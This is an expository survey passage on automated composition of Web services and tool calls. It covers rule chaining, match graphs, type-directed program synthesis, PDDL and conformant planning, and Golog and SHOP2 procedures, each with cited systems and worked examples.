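*SWORD* (Ponnekanti and Fox, 2002) describes one of the early systems of this kind. A developer describes each service as an if-then rule. For example, if a person's name, city and state are known, then that person's street address and phone number can be found. To create a new composite service, the developer states only its inputs and outputs. SWORD loads the rules into an off-the-shelf rule engine, runs them until they produce nothing new, and builds a plan from the rules that led to the requested outputs.

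One of Ponnekanti and Fox's examples finds driving directions between two people's homes. The rules contain variables for people, so the address rule can fire once for each person. They built seven composite services from ten basic ones, including a trip planner that connects a person's home, a restaurant and a cinema. Generating the trip plan took 0.98 seconds, including about 0.05 seconds for chaining. Running it took 15.7 seconds, mostly spent waiting for websites. The approach worked with ten services, but this test doesn't establish that it scales.

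SWORD keeps one plan, chosen arbitrarily if there are several. *Hybrid Optimization Algorithm for Large-Scale QoS-Aware Service Composition* (Rodriguez-Mier, Mucientes and Lama, 2015) instead keeps all the alternatives in a *service match graph*. Its nodes are the relevant services and their inputs and outputs, and an edge runs from each output to every input that can accept it. Two artificial services represent the request: a source that outputs I and a sink that takes O as input. For the Lisbon request, the source outputs a city and a day, and the sink takes weather.

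Their example is a request to check a payment for fraud, given an IP address and a merchant code. Two services in the graph can turn the IP address into a location, but one of them also needs a client ID, which only a third service can supply. The graph contains both routes, so a later search can compare them.

The same group measured how such graphs scale. In *An Integrated Semantic Web Service Discovery and Composition Framework* (2015), Rodriguez-Mier, Pedrinaci and colleagues built them for eight test sets of 158 to 8,119 services from a 2008 research contest. In a set of 4,113 services, the forward pass found 124 that could run. The system then dropped those that contributed nothing to the goal and merged those with interchangeable connections, leaving 70. From these it extracted a composition of 20 services in 12 rounds. Pruning and extraction together took 0.23 seconds.

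In practice, finding the matches takes longer than choosing among them. When the system had to query a database of services and concepts for every match, building the graph for the same 4,113 services took 120,881 queries and almost 20 minutes. With an index prepared in advance, it took 1.33 seconds. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 services with five unmatched inputs each, and the forward pass runs for ten rounds, each of which adds five new pieces of data. Comparing every new piece with every input takes 10 × 1,000 × 5 × 5 = 250,000 comparisons. An index that lists the services accepting each concept replaces these with 10 × 5 = 50 look-ups. If about ten services per round turn out to be relevant, checking their inputs takes another 2,500 comparisons.

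The system in *Graph based E-Government web service composition* (Elmaghraoui, Zaoui and colleagues, 2011) does even more of the work when providers publish their services. It computes the shortest path between every pair of services in advance, then looks up the relevant paths when a request arrives. But a path gives each service only one predecessor, so it can't represent `forecast`, which needs data from both `lookup_city` and `resolve_date`. Chaining services like this requires a structure that treats a service as reachable only when *all* its inputs are.

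The match graph of Rodriguez-Mier, Pedrinaci and colleagues has that structure, but it contains no cycles and has one node per service, so a composition cannot call the same service twice. It also omits preconditions and effects. They defend the omission by citing a finding that fewer than 5% of semantic Web services declared any.

### Generating programs from types

Programming-language researchers study a closely related problem called *component-based program synthesis*. Given the types of a program's inputs and output, a synthesizer writes a short program that calls functions from an existing library. These functions correspond to services. The functions that a library or Web service offers make up its application programming interface (API).

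*Component-Based Synthesis for Complex APIs* (Feng, Martins and colleagues, 2017) presents SyPet, a synthesizer for Java. In one example, a programmer wants a function that takes a shape, a point and an angle and returns the shape rotated about the point. The geometry library has 725 functions, and over 3.1 million programs with three calls have the right types. Types alone can't identify the intended program, so SyPet also requires at least one test, such as a rectangle and the result of rotating it by 90 degrees.

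SyPet represents the library as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each place stands for a type, and each token for a variable of that type. Calling a function removes a token for each of its inputs and adds one for its output. Copying steps let a program use a variable more than once. The rotation problem starts with one token each for the shape, the point and the angle, and should end with a single shape token and no unused data. A path from the start state to the end state gives an order of calls.

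The route doesn't determine which variable to pass as which argument. The library's rotation function takes three numbers, and the program has three available (the angle and the point's two coordinates), so there are six ways to assign them. SyPet uses a constraint solver to fill in the arguments, runs the resulting program on the test, and tries another if it fails. It found the correct rotation program in about two seconds, after generating 226 candidates.

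Feng and colleagues tested SyPet on 30 tasks from online forums and code repositories, with libraries of 751 to 9,578 functions. SyPet solved all 30 and never needed more than three tests for any task. Given 30 minutes per task, two earlier tools did worse: CodeHint solved 13 and InSynth solved one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to InSynth, which is designed to complete single lines of code.

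They also built a version that works like forward chaining, in which a function becomes reachable once all its inputs are. Its search takes polynomial time, whereas the equivalent search in a Petri net is PSPACE-complete, but this version solved only eight of the 30 tasks. It couldn't call a function twice, so it couldn't measure the distance between two points if the program first had to construct each point from its coordinates. It also produced many programs that ignored some of the supplied inputs, and each of these had to be tested and rejected. The Petri net search did better, despite its higher complexity, because it produced fewer wrong candidates.

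Testing candidates is harder with Web services, because a trial run might delete an account or post a message, and providers limit how many calls a client can make. *Type-Directed Program Synthesis for RESTful APIs* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2022) presents APIphany, a synthesizer designed around these restrictions. Its main example is a program that takes the name of a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, and returns the e-mail addresses of all the channel's members. The program has to make one call to find the channel's ID, another to list its members, and then a third kind of call for each member to fetch the address. Slack's OpenAPI description gives channel names, IDs and addresses the same type, "string".

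APIphany infers finer types from records of earlier successful calls. It starts by giving every text field its own type, then merges the types of two fields if the same value appears in both. For example, the same user ID appeared in a user's record, in a request for that user's details and in the "creator" field of a channel, so APIphany gave all three the same type. The programmer can then ask for a program that turns a channel name into a list of profile e-mail addresses.

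On 32 tasks for Slack and the payment services Stripe and Square, APIphany found the right program for 29 within 150 seconds. With the original types, it solved only four because too many programs fitted. With a separate type for every field and no merging, it solved five because one call's output never matched another call's input.

Even with the inferred types, more than 1,000 candidates remained for the Slack question. One wrong candidate returns the e-mail address of the channel's creator, which fits the types because the creator is also a user with a user ID. To rank the candidates without calling Slack, APIphany simulates each program using recorded responses, substituting the response to a similar call when it has no exact record. It ranks the creator program lower because that program always returns one address and the programmer asked for a list. The search generated the correct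 program 25,230th, and ranking moved it to fifth. Across all the tasks, ranking raised the number of correct programs in the top ten from 12 to 23.

### When the types match but the meaning doesn't

Suppose a shop's catalogue has two services, `net_price` and `gross_price`. Both take a product and return a price, but only `gross_price` includes sales tax. For a product that costs €100 before a 23% tax, they return 100 and 123. A customer who asks what she will pay needs `gross_price`. But if the request is {product} → {price}, both services fire in the first round and each is a valid composition under the formal definition, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

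Suppose the shop offers only `net_price` and `add_tax`, which takes a price and returns a price. The correct composition calls `net_price` and then `add_tax`. Forward chaining stops after `net_price` because it now has a price, and it returns the untaxed €100 to the customer. Even if it continued, it would not use `add_tax`, since that service's only output is already in K. The search is fast because it accumulates data, but for the same reason it can't use a service that changes a value but not its type.

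Splitting "price" into two concepts, price before tax and price after tax, fixes both cases. But someone has to define the concepts, and every provider has to apply them consistently. The split also causes trouble for general services, such as a currency converter that takes any price and returns a price. The converter would accept a price after tax, but its output would count only as a price, so the converter would no longer satisfy a request for a price after tax. The catalogue would need a separate description of the converter for each kind of price.

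Learning types from recorded calls, as APIphany does, avoids the annotation work but requires many calls. Guo and colleagues collected between 1,749 and 25,402 calls per API, and these covered only 30–40% of the available operations. The method also works poorly for prices. If one product costs €123 before tax and another costs €123 after tax, it could merge the two types of price because the values match. To reduce such errors, APIphany compares only text and integers above 1,000.

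Finer types cannot prevent every error, because a chain can lose the connection between the original input and the final output. Ponnekanti and Fox give the example of one service that turns a person's name into an address and another that turns an address into a phone number. SWORD chains them to find a phone number from a name. If John and Jack share an address but have separate phones, a request for John's number returns Jack's as well. Every type in the chain is correct, since the address is John's and both results are phone numbers at that address.

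SWORD's designers also state that if one service leads from *a* to *b* and another from *b* to *c*, the chained result is certain if *b* determines either *a* or *c*. For example, a chain from a person to an address to a phone number is safe if the address belongs to only one person or has only one phone. A program given information about which data determine which others could therefore flag unsafe chains. SWORD's designers chose to return uncertain results anyway, reasoning that some information is better than none. That is sensible when a person can call both numbers, but not when the next service sends a confidential message to whichever number comes first.

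The available remedies deal with different errors.

| Remedy | Separates the two price services? | Detects the shared-address problem? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer concepts | Yes | No | Agreeing on the concepts and annotating every service |
| Types learned from calls | Only if no values coincide | No | Thousands of recorded calls |
| Tests with known answers | Yes | Only if a test uses a shared address | Knowing a correct answer and being able to make trial calls safely |
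| Simulation from recorded calls | No, since both return one price | Sometimes, if two numbers come back | Recorded calls, with approximate results |
| Declared dependencies | No | Yes | Stating for each service which data determine which others |
| Review by a developer | If the descriptions mention tax | If the developer thinks of it | A person's time for every new composition |

Elmaghraoui and colleagues criticize an earlier system for matching only inputs and outputs, because such matching cannot guarantee that the composition does what the user requested. The same criticism applies to their own system. It compares the concepts attached to inputs and outputs and adds scores for cost, speed and availability, but none of these records how a service's output relates to its input.

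## Planning with preconditions, effects and missing information

Signatures also leave out what a call changes in the world, and these changes can make a request fail if the calls run in the wrong order. Suppose a phone assistant has one tool that sends text messages and another that starts low-battery mode. Sending a message needs cellular service, and starting low-battery mode turns cellular service off. If the user says "Text Ana that I'm running late and put the phone in low-battery mode", the assistant has to send the message first.

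*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tests tool-calling agents on a simulated phone with similar dependencies. There, too, sending a message requires cellular service, and an agent cannot turn the service on while the phone is in low-battery mode. The toy version adds the rule that low-battery mode cuts off the service.

### Why the order of calls matters

In PDDL, the two tools look like this, with the arguments left out:

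```
(:action send_message
  :precondition (and (have_number) (have_text) (cellular_on))
  :effect       (message_sent))

(:action start_low_battery_mode
  :effect       (and (low_battery_mode) (not (cellular_on))))
```

In an effect, `not` marks a fact that the action deletes. The initial state is {have_number, have_text, cellular_on}, and the goal is {message_sent, low_battery_mode}.

| First call | State after the first call | Can the other call run? |
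|---|---|---|
| `send_message` | have_number, have_text, cellular_on, message_sent | Yes, and it completes the goal |
| `start_low_battery_mode` | have_number, have_text, low_battery_mode | No, because `cellular_on` is gone |

A planner that ignored delete effects would keep `cellular_on` in the state after low-battery mode starts, so it would accept both orders. Forward chaining over signatures has the same problem. The low-battery tool has no inputs, and the assistant already has all the message tool's inputs, so both tools fire in the first round and their signatures give no basis for ordering them.

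On this phone, an agent that starts low-battery mode before sending the message can recover. It has to stop the mode, turn cellular service back on, send the message and start the mode again. This brings the total to six calls instead of two, including the failed attempt to send. Recovery is harder if the first call paid a bill or cancelled a booking.

### Turning a service into a planning action

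Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, give a rule that turns a tool description into a planning action. In their notation, the fact Available(x) means that the system has some value for x. For a tool *c*:

- Pre(c) = Available(each required input) ∪ conditions on the world
- Add(c) = Available(each output) ∪ facts about the world that c makes true
- Del(c) = facts about the world that c makes false

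For `send_message`, a program can read Available(number) and Available(text) directly from the input schema. Someone has to write the cellular condition by hand, because the schema has no field for it. Shrestha and colleagues do not attempt to extract such rules from prose automatically. If a tool has no output schema, their program infers the outputs from naming conventions and documented connections between tools.

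Available(latitude) doesn't specify which place the latitude belongs to, the same ambiguity as in the earlier comparison of Lisbon and Oslo. Shrestha and colleagues accept this because it keeps the planning problem small, but the plan can be too short. In one example, a user wants Monday's weather for Paris, and both Monday's and Tuesday's for Nice. The request takes seven calls, but the planner returns five, because a single city lookup makes a latitude "available" for every forecast. Another part of the system has to add the missing lookups during execution.

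The rule combines facts about the data the system holds, which planning researchers call its knowledge, with facts about the world outside the system.

| | Knowledge | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition of `send_message` | The system has Ana's number | The phone has cellular service |
| Effect of `send_message` | The system has a delivery receipt | Ana has the message |

*Web Service Composition as AI Planning* (Peer, 2005) distinguishes information goals, which a planner should reach only through calls that read data, from achievement goals, which allow it to change things. In the paper's example, a planner that doesn't separate the two could meet the goal of finding out an item's colour by painting the item red and then reporting that it is red. Likewise, a planner asked for a customer's delivery address could overwrite the address and return the new one.

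Many services both change the world and gather information. Baier and McIlraith, in *On planning with programs that sense* (2006), describe a program that sprays an object with paint, inspects it, and goes over it with a brush if the spray has not covered it well. The physical effect is a well-painted object. If the object was badly painted at the start, the inspection also reveals whether the spray gun is broken, which is a knowledge effect. A later step in the plan could use that information to order a repair.

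Baier and McIlraith also show that a program can be physically possible but impossible to carry out for lack of information. For example, a system given the instruction "if the flight is full, book the train, otherwise book the flight" may be able to make either booking, but it cannot choose between them until a call has returned the number of free seats. A planner that checks only physical preconditions would accept the instruction without that call.

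### Searching for a plan

Because planning with delete effects is PSPACE-complete, a program can solve it with polynomial memory but may need exponential time. Even a small problem can have a very long shortest plan. For example, if a counter has 20 binary digits and each action can only raise it by one, getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 steps.

Service compositions are rarely that long, and planners usually avoid the worst case by estimating how far each state is from the goal. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner does this by solving a simplified problem without delete effects. Suppose the phone starts in low-battery mode with no cellular service, and the user wants to send the message and leave the phone in low-battery mode. The real plan has four calls: turn off low-battery mode, turn on cellular service, send the message, and turn low-battery mode back on. The simplified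 plan has only the first three, because turning off low-battery mode no longer deletes the fact that it is on.

The estimate is one call too low, but it still guides the search. After the first two calls, the planner can either send the message or restart low-battery mode. Sending the message leaves an estimated one call to the goal, while restarting the mode returns the planner to its starting state, where the estimate is three, so it explores sending first.

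Such estimates don't change the worst case, and some problems are still too hard for any planner. But according to *SmartPM* (2018), classical planners can produce plans with thousands of actions for problems described by hundreds of facts. Most service compositions need far fewer actions, so missing information is often a bigger obstacle than the size of the search.

### The softbot as an information gatherer

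Classical planners usually assume that any fact not listed in the initial state is false, which is called the *closed-world assumption*. This works for a robot in a room whose contents someone has listed. Peer calls it unrealistic for Web services because a shopping program, for example, may lack information about which retailer sells the product.

Service calls can also create objects that did not exist when planning began, such as a reservation made through a booking service. Most planners start by replacing each action schema with a separate action for every combination of objects, so a schema for sending any of 50 files to any of 100 people becomes 5,000 actions. Such a planner cannot list actions for a reservation that has no name yet.

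The Internet Softbot made calls to find information it lacked. One of Etzioni and Weld's examples is the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). Even if the softbot already has a record of one Mitchell there, it runs `finger`, a command that lists the university's Mitchells, and asks the user to choose if there are several. Under the closed-world assumption, it would conclude that the Mitchell on record is the only one and might send the memos to the wrong person.

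The softbot also records that its list of Mitchells at CMU is now complete. Peer describes a general form of this method, in which a planner keeps one database of facts and another recording where those facts are complete. After downloading a retailer's full product list, the planner can conclude that the retailer doesn't sell an item missing from the list, without concluding anything about other shops. The softbot needed such conclusions to handle requests like "Get all of Ginsberg's technical reports that aren't already stored locally".

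The softbot used placeholders to plan with values it didn't have yet. Its netfind action lists a person's user ID and machine as effects, and the call fills in both. Some searches, such as looking for every Mitchell on the Internet, took too much work to run. The softbot therefore estimated the work before searching and, if the estimate was high, asked the user for the person's workplace or city.

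### Plans that work whatever the unknown facts

To gather missing information, a planner has to call services before its plan is complete. It can instead look for a sequence of calls that reaches the goal whatever the missing facts turn out to be, which researchers call *conformant planning*. *Web Service Composition as Planning, Revisited* (Hoffmann, Bertoli and Pistore, 2007) connected this idea to service composition. The same three researchers and Malte Helmert developed it in a longer paper, *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2009).

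In this formulation, a service has inputs, preconditions, outputs and effects, and each output is a new object. For example, `book_ticket` takes a train *x* and creates a ticket *y*, with the effects train_ticket(y) and ticket_for(y, x). The ontology supplies *integrity constraints*, rules that hold in every state. One rule is that every train ticket is a ticket, so the planner can pass *y* to a service that accepts any ticket.

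Constraints can also narrow down missing information. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, a user wants a report on a protein and can say only that it is a cell protein. The report needs information about the protein's structure code, which may be G, H or I, and about its three-dimensional shape, which may be 1n55 or 1kw3. Each code and each shape has its own information service, and a sixth service combines the results. The ontology contains these rules:

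- every protein has at least one of the two shapes;
- a cell protein with shape 1n55 has code H;
- a cell protein without shape 1n55 has code G.

The code must therefore include G or H, and the planner can leave out the service for code I. The plan calls the services for G and H, then the two shape services, then the one that combines the results. Some of these calls may not apply to the protein, but in this formulation a call whose precondition is false does nothing, so the plan works as long as one call of each pair applies. This lets the planner handle outputs that only sometimes suit the next input, the case labelled "subsumes" in the earlier matching table.

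### The forward-effects case

Integrity constraints make even one call hard to analyse. Suppose a subscriber cannot hold a premium plan, a student discount and a referral credit all at once. She has the discount and the credit, and a call gives her the premium plan. She must then lose the discount or the credit, but the constraint doesn't determine which. Hoffmann and colleagues keep every outcome that changes the old state minimally. Here there are two, because she needs to lose only one of them, and a plan has to work in both outcomes. Researchers call the calculation of these outcomes *belief update*.

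Belief update makes it hard even to check a finished plan. In ordinary conformant planning, a bad plan has a short counterexample, a possible situation in which the plan fails. A program can verify the counterexample quickly, so plan checking is in the complexity class coNP. With general constraints, the program also has to verify that each outcome in the counterexample is a minimal change, which is a hard problem. Plan checking then becomes Π₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder than coNP.

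Hoffmann and colleagues avoid the extra difficulty in a special case that they call *forward effects*. It has two conditions:

- every effect of a service mentions at least one object that the call creates;
- within each constraint, every condition applies to the same objects.

`book_ticket` meets the first condition because both its effects mention the new ticket *y*. The rule that every train ticket is a ticket meets the second because both halves concern the same object. Under these conditions, a call cannot change anything about existing objects, so the planner keeps the old state and computes only the new objects' properties. Plan checking returns to coNP, the same complexity class as in ordinary conformant planning.

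A rule such as "anyone who holds a staff ticket is an employee" violates the second condition because it links a ticket to a person, so creating a ticket could add a fact about someone who already existed. Systems that chain outputs to inputs generally ignore such consequences. Ignoring them is safe in the forward-effects case because there are none.

With forward effects, a service cannot change an existing object. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example of an action that spills coffee into the machine that analyses protein shapes. The action should delete the shape information already obtained, but it can only create a new object that lacks such information. The low-battery example has the same problem because starting the mode changes the state of an existing phone. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a planner could safely allow such changes to facts that appear in no constraint, which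 would include cellular service.

Even under forward effects, calls can keep creating new objects. This makes it undecidable whether a plan exists, so no program can always give a correct answer. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this a minor concern, since most planners search until they run out of time. But planners lose a useful property of forward chaining, which always stops and can report, for example, that no service supplies a flight number.

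### How well it worked

For their experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues restricted the problem further, so that effects mention *only* new objects. This rules out the effect ticket_for(y, x), because *x* is the train that the user supplied. The planner can establish that the user will have a ticket but not which train it is for, much as SWORD could find a phone number without keeping the link to its owner.

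In return, they could use an existing conformant planner, Conformant-FF. They gave it a fixed list of objects that calls might create and stated the properties of these objects in the initial state. The only effect of a call was to mark its outputs as existing. This solves the problem of unnamed reservations, provided that the list includes enough of them.

The first set of tests used chains of artificial services. Each step had several possible cases, with a separate service for each, such as a different office for each region of a country. With 16 cases per step, Conformant-FF easily planned six steps, a composition of 96 services. With a shortcut that allows a call only if its inputs are certain to exist, it planned the longest chains tested, which had more than 300 services. The shortcut can make the planner miss valid plans, but the planner still succeeded in these tests.

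For comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues ran DLVK, a planner that handles a wider range of constraints directly. Even when given the correct plan length, it rarely got beyond a single step within the ten-minute limit. This supports the claim that restricting the constraints makes planning faster, but the two programs solve different problems, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

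Irrelevant services caused more trouble. When the researchers added a second chain that contributed nothing to the goal, Conformant-FF without the shortcut solved only two problems with more than one step, both with just two cases per step. The extra chain made no difference when the planner used the shortcut. Most services in a real catalogue are irrelevant to a given request, so a practical system would have to remove many of them before planning, as the match-graph systems do.

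In another set of tests, complicated constraints determined which services a request needed. The planner produced shorter plans when fewer services were relevant, so it was using the constraints rather than calling every service. But all the tests were artificial, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that neither their method nor most other planning-based composition methods had been tried on real applications.

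The 96-service plan is also much longer than a system with access to results would need. At each step, such a system could check which of the 16 cases holds and call only the matching service, making six calls plus the checks. A conformant plan is most useful when those checks are impossible or use more resources than the extra calls.

### Where the planners' assumptions fail

Classical planning assumes complete information, predictable effects and a world that only actions change, according to *Introduction to AI Planning*. The planners in this section drop some of these assumptions and add others.

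| Assumption | How a service can break it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The initial state lists every true fact | CMU has Mitchells who are not in the softbot's records | Record where information is complete and make calls to fill the gaps |
| The set of objects is fixed | A booking creates a reservation | Name possible outputs in advance |
| A call has its listed effects | The service times out or returns an empty result | Plan for several outcomes, or plan again |
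| Nothing else changes the world | Another customer buys the last seat after the planner has checked | Check again just before booking |
| A call that doesn't apply does nothing | The provider charges for rejected requests | Test the precondition before calling |
| The goal describes only the final state | A return trip from Vienna to Zurich ends where it began | Divide the goal into stages |

Peer's return-trip example is easy to handle, since the goal can be to own two tickets. Side effects are harder, because users rarely list everything that should stay the same. Etzioni and Weld consider the request "Reduce disk utilization below 90%". A planner could delete irreplaceable files and still produce a formally correct plan, because the goal doesn't mention those files. They proposed that the softbot should refuse destructive changes, limit its use of valuable resources and restore the world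 as closely as possible to its original state, but had not yet implemented these rules.

Such rules also depend on accurate descriptions. If the description of `start_low_battery_mode` omits the loss of cellular service, even a planner that handles delete effects correctly will accept the wrong order, and the phone will go into low-battery mode before Ana gets her message.

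## Composing from a procedure written in advance

Many requests don't need a search from scratch, because people already know the steps. Nearly everyone who arranges a business trip books travel there, a place to stay and local transport. The hard part is choosing the flight, hotel and car that suit a particular traveller. In *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, McIlraith and Son (2002) proposed having a person write the general procedure once and leave these choices open for a program to make for each user.

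### A travel procedure in Golog

Golog is a programming language from the University of Toronto. Its basic steps are planning actions, which here are calls to services. In simplified notation, McIlraith and Son's travel procedure looks roughly like this:

```
procedure travel(home, destination, dates)
  choose one:
    - book_flight(home, destination, dates), then book_car(destination, dates)
    - book_car(home, dates)
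  book_hotel(destination, dates)
  send_itinerary
  update_expense_claim

procedure book_flight(from, to, dates)
  search_flights(from, to, dates)
  pick a flight that costs less than the user's maximum
  buy_ticket(flight)
```

Golog has the usual sequences, if-then-else conditions and loops. It also has unusual constructs that leave choices open, "choose one" for actions and "pick" for values. In most languages, the programmer would have to write a rule for each choice. A Golog interpreter instead searches for choices that let the procedure run to its end. For example, if every flight costs too much, the interpreter goes back and tries the option of driving.

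To adapt a procedure to its user, McIlraith and Son added a condition called *desirable*. Ordinary Golog allows an action whenever its preconditions hold. In their version, the action must also be desirable, which it is unless one of the user's constraints rules it out. Their example is Marielle, who flies only if the drive would take more than three hours and who has to be at home on certain dates. Her two constraints give this rule:

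desirable(buy_ticket(from, to, date)) ⇔ drive_time(from, to) > 3 hours ∧ (to = home ∨ ¬must_be_home(date))

The first half is her own rule about driving. The second half comes from a constraint on where she is, which the system turns into a condition on buying tickets. A ticket is undesirable if it would take her anywhere but home on a date when she has to be home. The interpreter can therefore reject the purchase before working out the rest of the trip. It must choose driving for a journey from Lisbon to Évora, about an hour and a half by road, but may choose either option for Madrid, about six hours away. A colleague with different rules can use the same procedure.

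A fixed sequence of steps fails if one step makes the next impossible. For example, buying a flight may take the user's credit card over its limit, so the same card cannot be used to rent a car. If the rental cannot directly follow the purchase, McIlraith and Son's *order* construct, written `buy_ticket : rent_car`, uses a small planner to search for actions that would make it possible, such as paying off part of the balance, and inserts them between the two steps. This search can be slow, so they advise using the construct with discretion.

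A shared procedure must also work for users who start with different information. McIlraith and Son call a program *knowledge self-sufficient* if it never fails for lack of information. The system must be able to establish the answer to each test and, before each action, whether the action is possible and desirable. The procedure above fails this standard for Marielle, because her rule depends on the driving time and no step looks it up. The author could add a call to a map service or require users to supply the time. A program is *physically self-sufficient* if it also has some way to reach its end. For programs without loops, a theorem prover can check both properties in advance. This check doesn't work with unlimited loops, but an author can set a maximum number of repetitions.

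### Looking things up while planning

An interpreter that executed every call immediately could not take back a ticket if the rest of the trip fell through. One that called nothing until it had a complete plan would need a branch for every result that a flight search might return. McIlraith and Son's interpreter runs information-providing services at once and only simulates world-altering ones. An invented trip from Lisbon to Madrid shows how this works:

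| Call | Does it really run? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `get_driving_time` | Yes | Six hours, so flying is allowed |
| `search_flights` | Yes | One flight costs less than the maximum |
| `buy_ticket` | No | The interpreter records a ticket in its simulated state |
| `search_cars` in Madrid | Yes | No cars for those dates, so the interpreter discards the ticket and tries driving |
| `search_cars` in Lisbon | Yes | One car is free |
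| `book_car` in Lisbon | No | The interpreter records the booking and goes on to the hotel |

Nothing has been bought yet, so no refunds are needed. The interpreter's final output includes a list of bookings to make, which a person can approve before any are made. The interpreter can also offer several alternative lists.

The method relies on what McIlraith and Son call the *invocation and reasonable persistence assumption*. Every information-providing service must be able to run from the start, and the facts it returns must stay true until the system has used them, regardless of what the program or anyone else does in the meantime. Flight timetables usually meet this condition, but stock prices don't, and the availability of the last seat on a popular flight probably doesn't either. When the assumption is doubtful, the system can repeat the look-ups as it makes the bookings, or plan separate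 branches for the facts most likely to change.

McIlraith and Son proved that, under this assumption, running all the look-ups first and then the bookings leaves the world in the same state as running them in their original order. Their program looked up data on real websites but never executed a world-altering service, for what they call practical and financial reasons. They report that the travel procedure handled different tasks and constraints well, but they give no timings or success rates.

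### Splitting tasks with SHOP2

*Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning* is another way to use a written procedure. The user supplies a task, and the planner splits it into smaller tasks until each is a single action. *HTN Planning for Web Service Composition Using SHOP2* (Sirin, Parsia and colleagues, 2004) applied the HTN planner SHOP2 to services described in OWL-S.

In their example, Bill and Joan's mother has pain and tingling in her legs. Her doctor prescribes a drug and orders an MRI scan, an electromyography test and a follow-up appointment. Bill and Joan would like the two tests close together in time and place, so that only one of them has to drive. If that is impossible, they want the tests on different days, so that each of them drives once. The follow-up must come after both tests. Arranging this by hand could mean trying every pair of appointments at every pair of nearby clinics.

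SHOP2 needs two kinds of knowledge. An *operator* is an ordinary planning action, such as booking one appointment. A *method* shows how to split a larger task and under what conditions. A simplified method for the two tests might read:

```
task arrange_tests
  if two nearby appointments, close in time, suit one driver:
      book the MRI scan
      book the electromyography
      add both to that driver's calendar
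  otherwise, if appointments on two days suit Bill and Joan:
      book the MRI scan and add it to Bill's calendar
      book the electromyography and add it to Joan's calendar
```

Planning starts with a list of tasks and repeats these steps:

1. Take the first task. If the list is empty, the plan is complete.
2. If one operator can carry out the task and its preconditions hold, add it to the plan and update the simulated state.
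3. If the task is larger, replace it with the subtasks of a method that applies.
4. If nothing applies, return to an earlier choice and try another option.

SHOP2 plans the steps in the order they will run, so it has a full description of the simulated state at each step. Its preconditions can therefore include calls to outside programs, such as one that looks up a clinic's free appointments.

### From OWL-S to methods and operators

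OWL-S has constructs much like Golog's for describing a *composite process*, a service made up of other services. Sirin and colleagues' translator converts each OWL-S process into a form SHOP2 can use.

| OWL-S process | SHOP2 translation |
|---|---|
| Single service with effects only | An operator with the same inputs, preconditions and effects |
| Single service with outputs only | An operator whose precondition calls the service and whose effect stores the answer; SHOP2 leaves it out of the final plan |
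| Sequence | A method with an ordered list of subtasks |
| Choice | One method for each option |
| If-then-else | A method with two cases, the second of which applies when the first does not |
| Repeat-while | A method that runs the loop body and then calls itself again, until the condition is false |
| Unordered steps | A method whose subtasks can run in any order, but one at a time |
| Parallel steps | No translation |

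Under the translator's rules, a service may have outputs or effects, but not both. SHOP2 runs services with outputs during planning, so if one of them also took a payment, the planner could charge the user for a trip it later abandoned. But many ordinary services have both outputs and effects. A booking service usually returns a confirmation number, and the `create_basket` tool described earlier creates a basket and returns its number. In an earlier version of the work, *Automating DAML-S Web Services Composition Using SHOP2* (2003), Wu, Parsia and colleagues acknowledge that a later step may depend on such an output. They suggest plans that branch on the possible outputs, but their system couldn't produce such plans.

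SHOP2 cannot run steps in parallel either. For the Lisbon weather request, it would call `lookup_city` and `resolve_date` one after the other. The delay is trivial there but matters when each call takes a minute. *Combining Description Logic Reasoning with AI Planning for Composition of Web Services* (Sirin, 2006) later included a translation for steps that run in parallel and then join.

Calling services during planning causes a subtler problem. Suppose a hospital's service lists 10:00 as free, and SHOP2 simulates booking the MRI scan for that time. The hospital has no record of the simulated booking, so if SHOP2 calls the service again, it will still list 10:00 as free, and SHOP2 could book the electromyography for the same time. Sirin and colleagues prevent this by calling each information-providing service at most once for the same inputs and storing the answer. They also have to assume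 that no two services return the same information, since a second service could also list 10:00 as free after the simulated booking.

### Proofs and demonstrations

Sirin and colleagues proved that their translation preserves the meaning of an OWL-S process. A sequence of calls is a valid SHOP2 plan exactly when it is a valid run of the corresponding Golog program. Golog and SHOP2 are therefore largely equivalent apart from notation, although Sirin and colleagues suspect that SHOP2 is faster. The proof doesn't cover unordered steps, and it assumes that only single services have preconditions and that the initial information is complete. They argue that the result extends to look-ups during planning, provided every look-up can run from the start, finishes, and always gives the same answer.

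Their demonstration used both real and simulated services. The real ones had no OWL-S descriptions, so the team wrote them, along with a missing WSDL description for an online pharmacy. No service existed for fetching a prescription from a doctor's system, and booking a real appointment for every test run was impractical, so the team simulated both services. The user entered the maximum distance to a clinic in a pop-up window, and the answer could change the plan.

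SHOP2 found the best solution in every case they tried, including one in which Bill and Joan had to drive on separate days. But they describe the test set only as "several instances" and report no planning times. In a variant that used an ontology reasoner to check preconditions, SHOP2 spent most of the planning time waiting for remote services and did nothing else while it waited. Georgievski and Aiello (2014) report in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* that a later version explored other options during the delay. They also found that nobody had evaluated HTN composition in a real setting, so the evidence for it consisted mostly of proofs and small examples.

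### Adding preferences

Marielle's constraints are absolute. If every trip breaks one of them, the interpreter finds no composition. Many wishes are weaker than that, and some conflict. Sohrabi, Prokoshyna and McIlraith (2009), in *Web Service Composition via the Customization of Golog Programs with User Preferences*, therefore let users rank the possible outcomes. Each outcome gets a weight from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. Lara, one of their imaginary travellers, has these preferences about rental cars:

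- company: National 0, Alamo 0.2, Avis 0.8, any other 1;
- type: SUV 0, compact 0.2, any other 1.

When a user wants several things at once, the composition's score is the largest of the weights. An SUV from Alamo scores max(0.2, 0) = 0.2, and a compact from Avis scores max(0.8, 0.2) = 0.8, so the system recommends the SUV. But Lara also wants to avoid Hilton hotels. If a Hilton has the only free room, every composition scores 1, so her preferences about cars no longer affect the score, although she presumably still cares about them.

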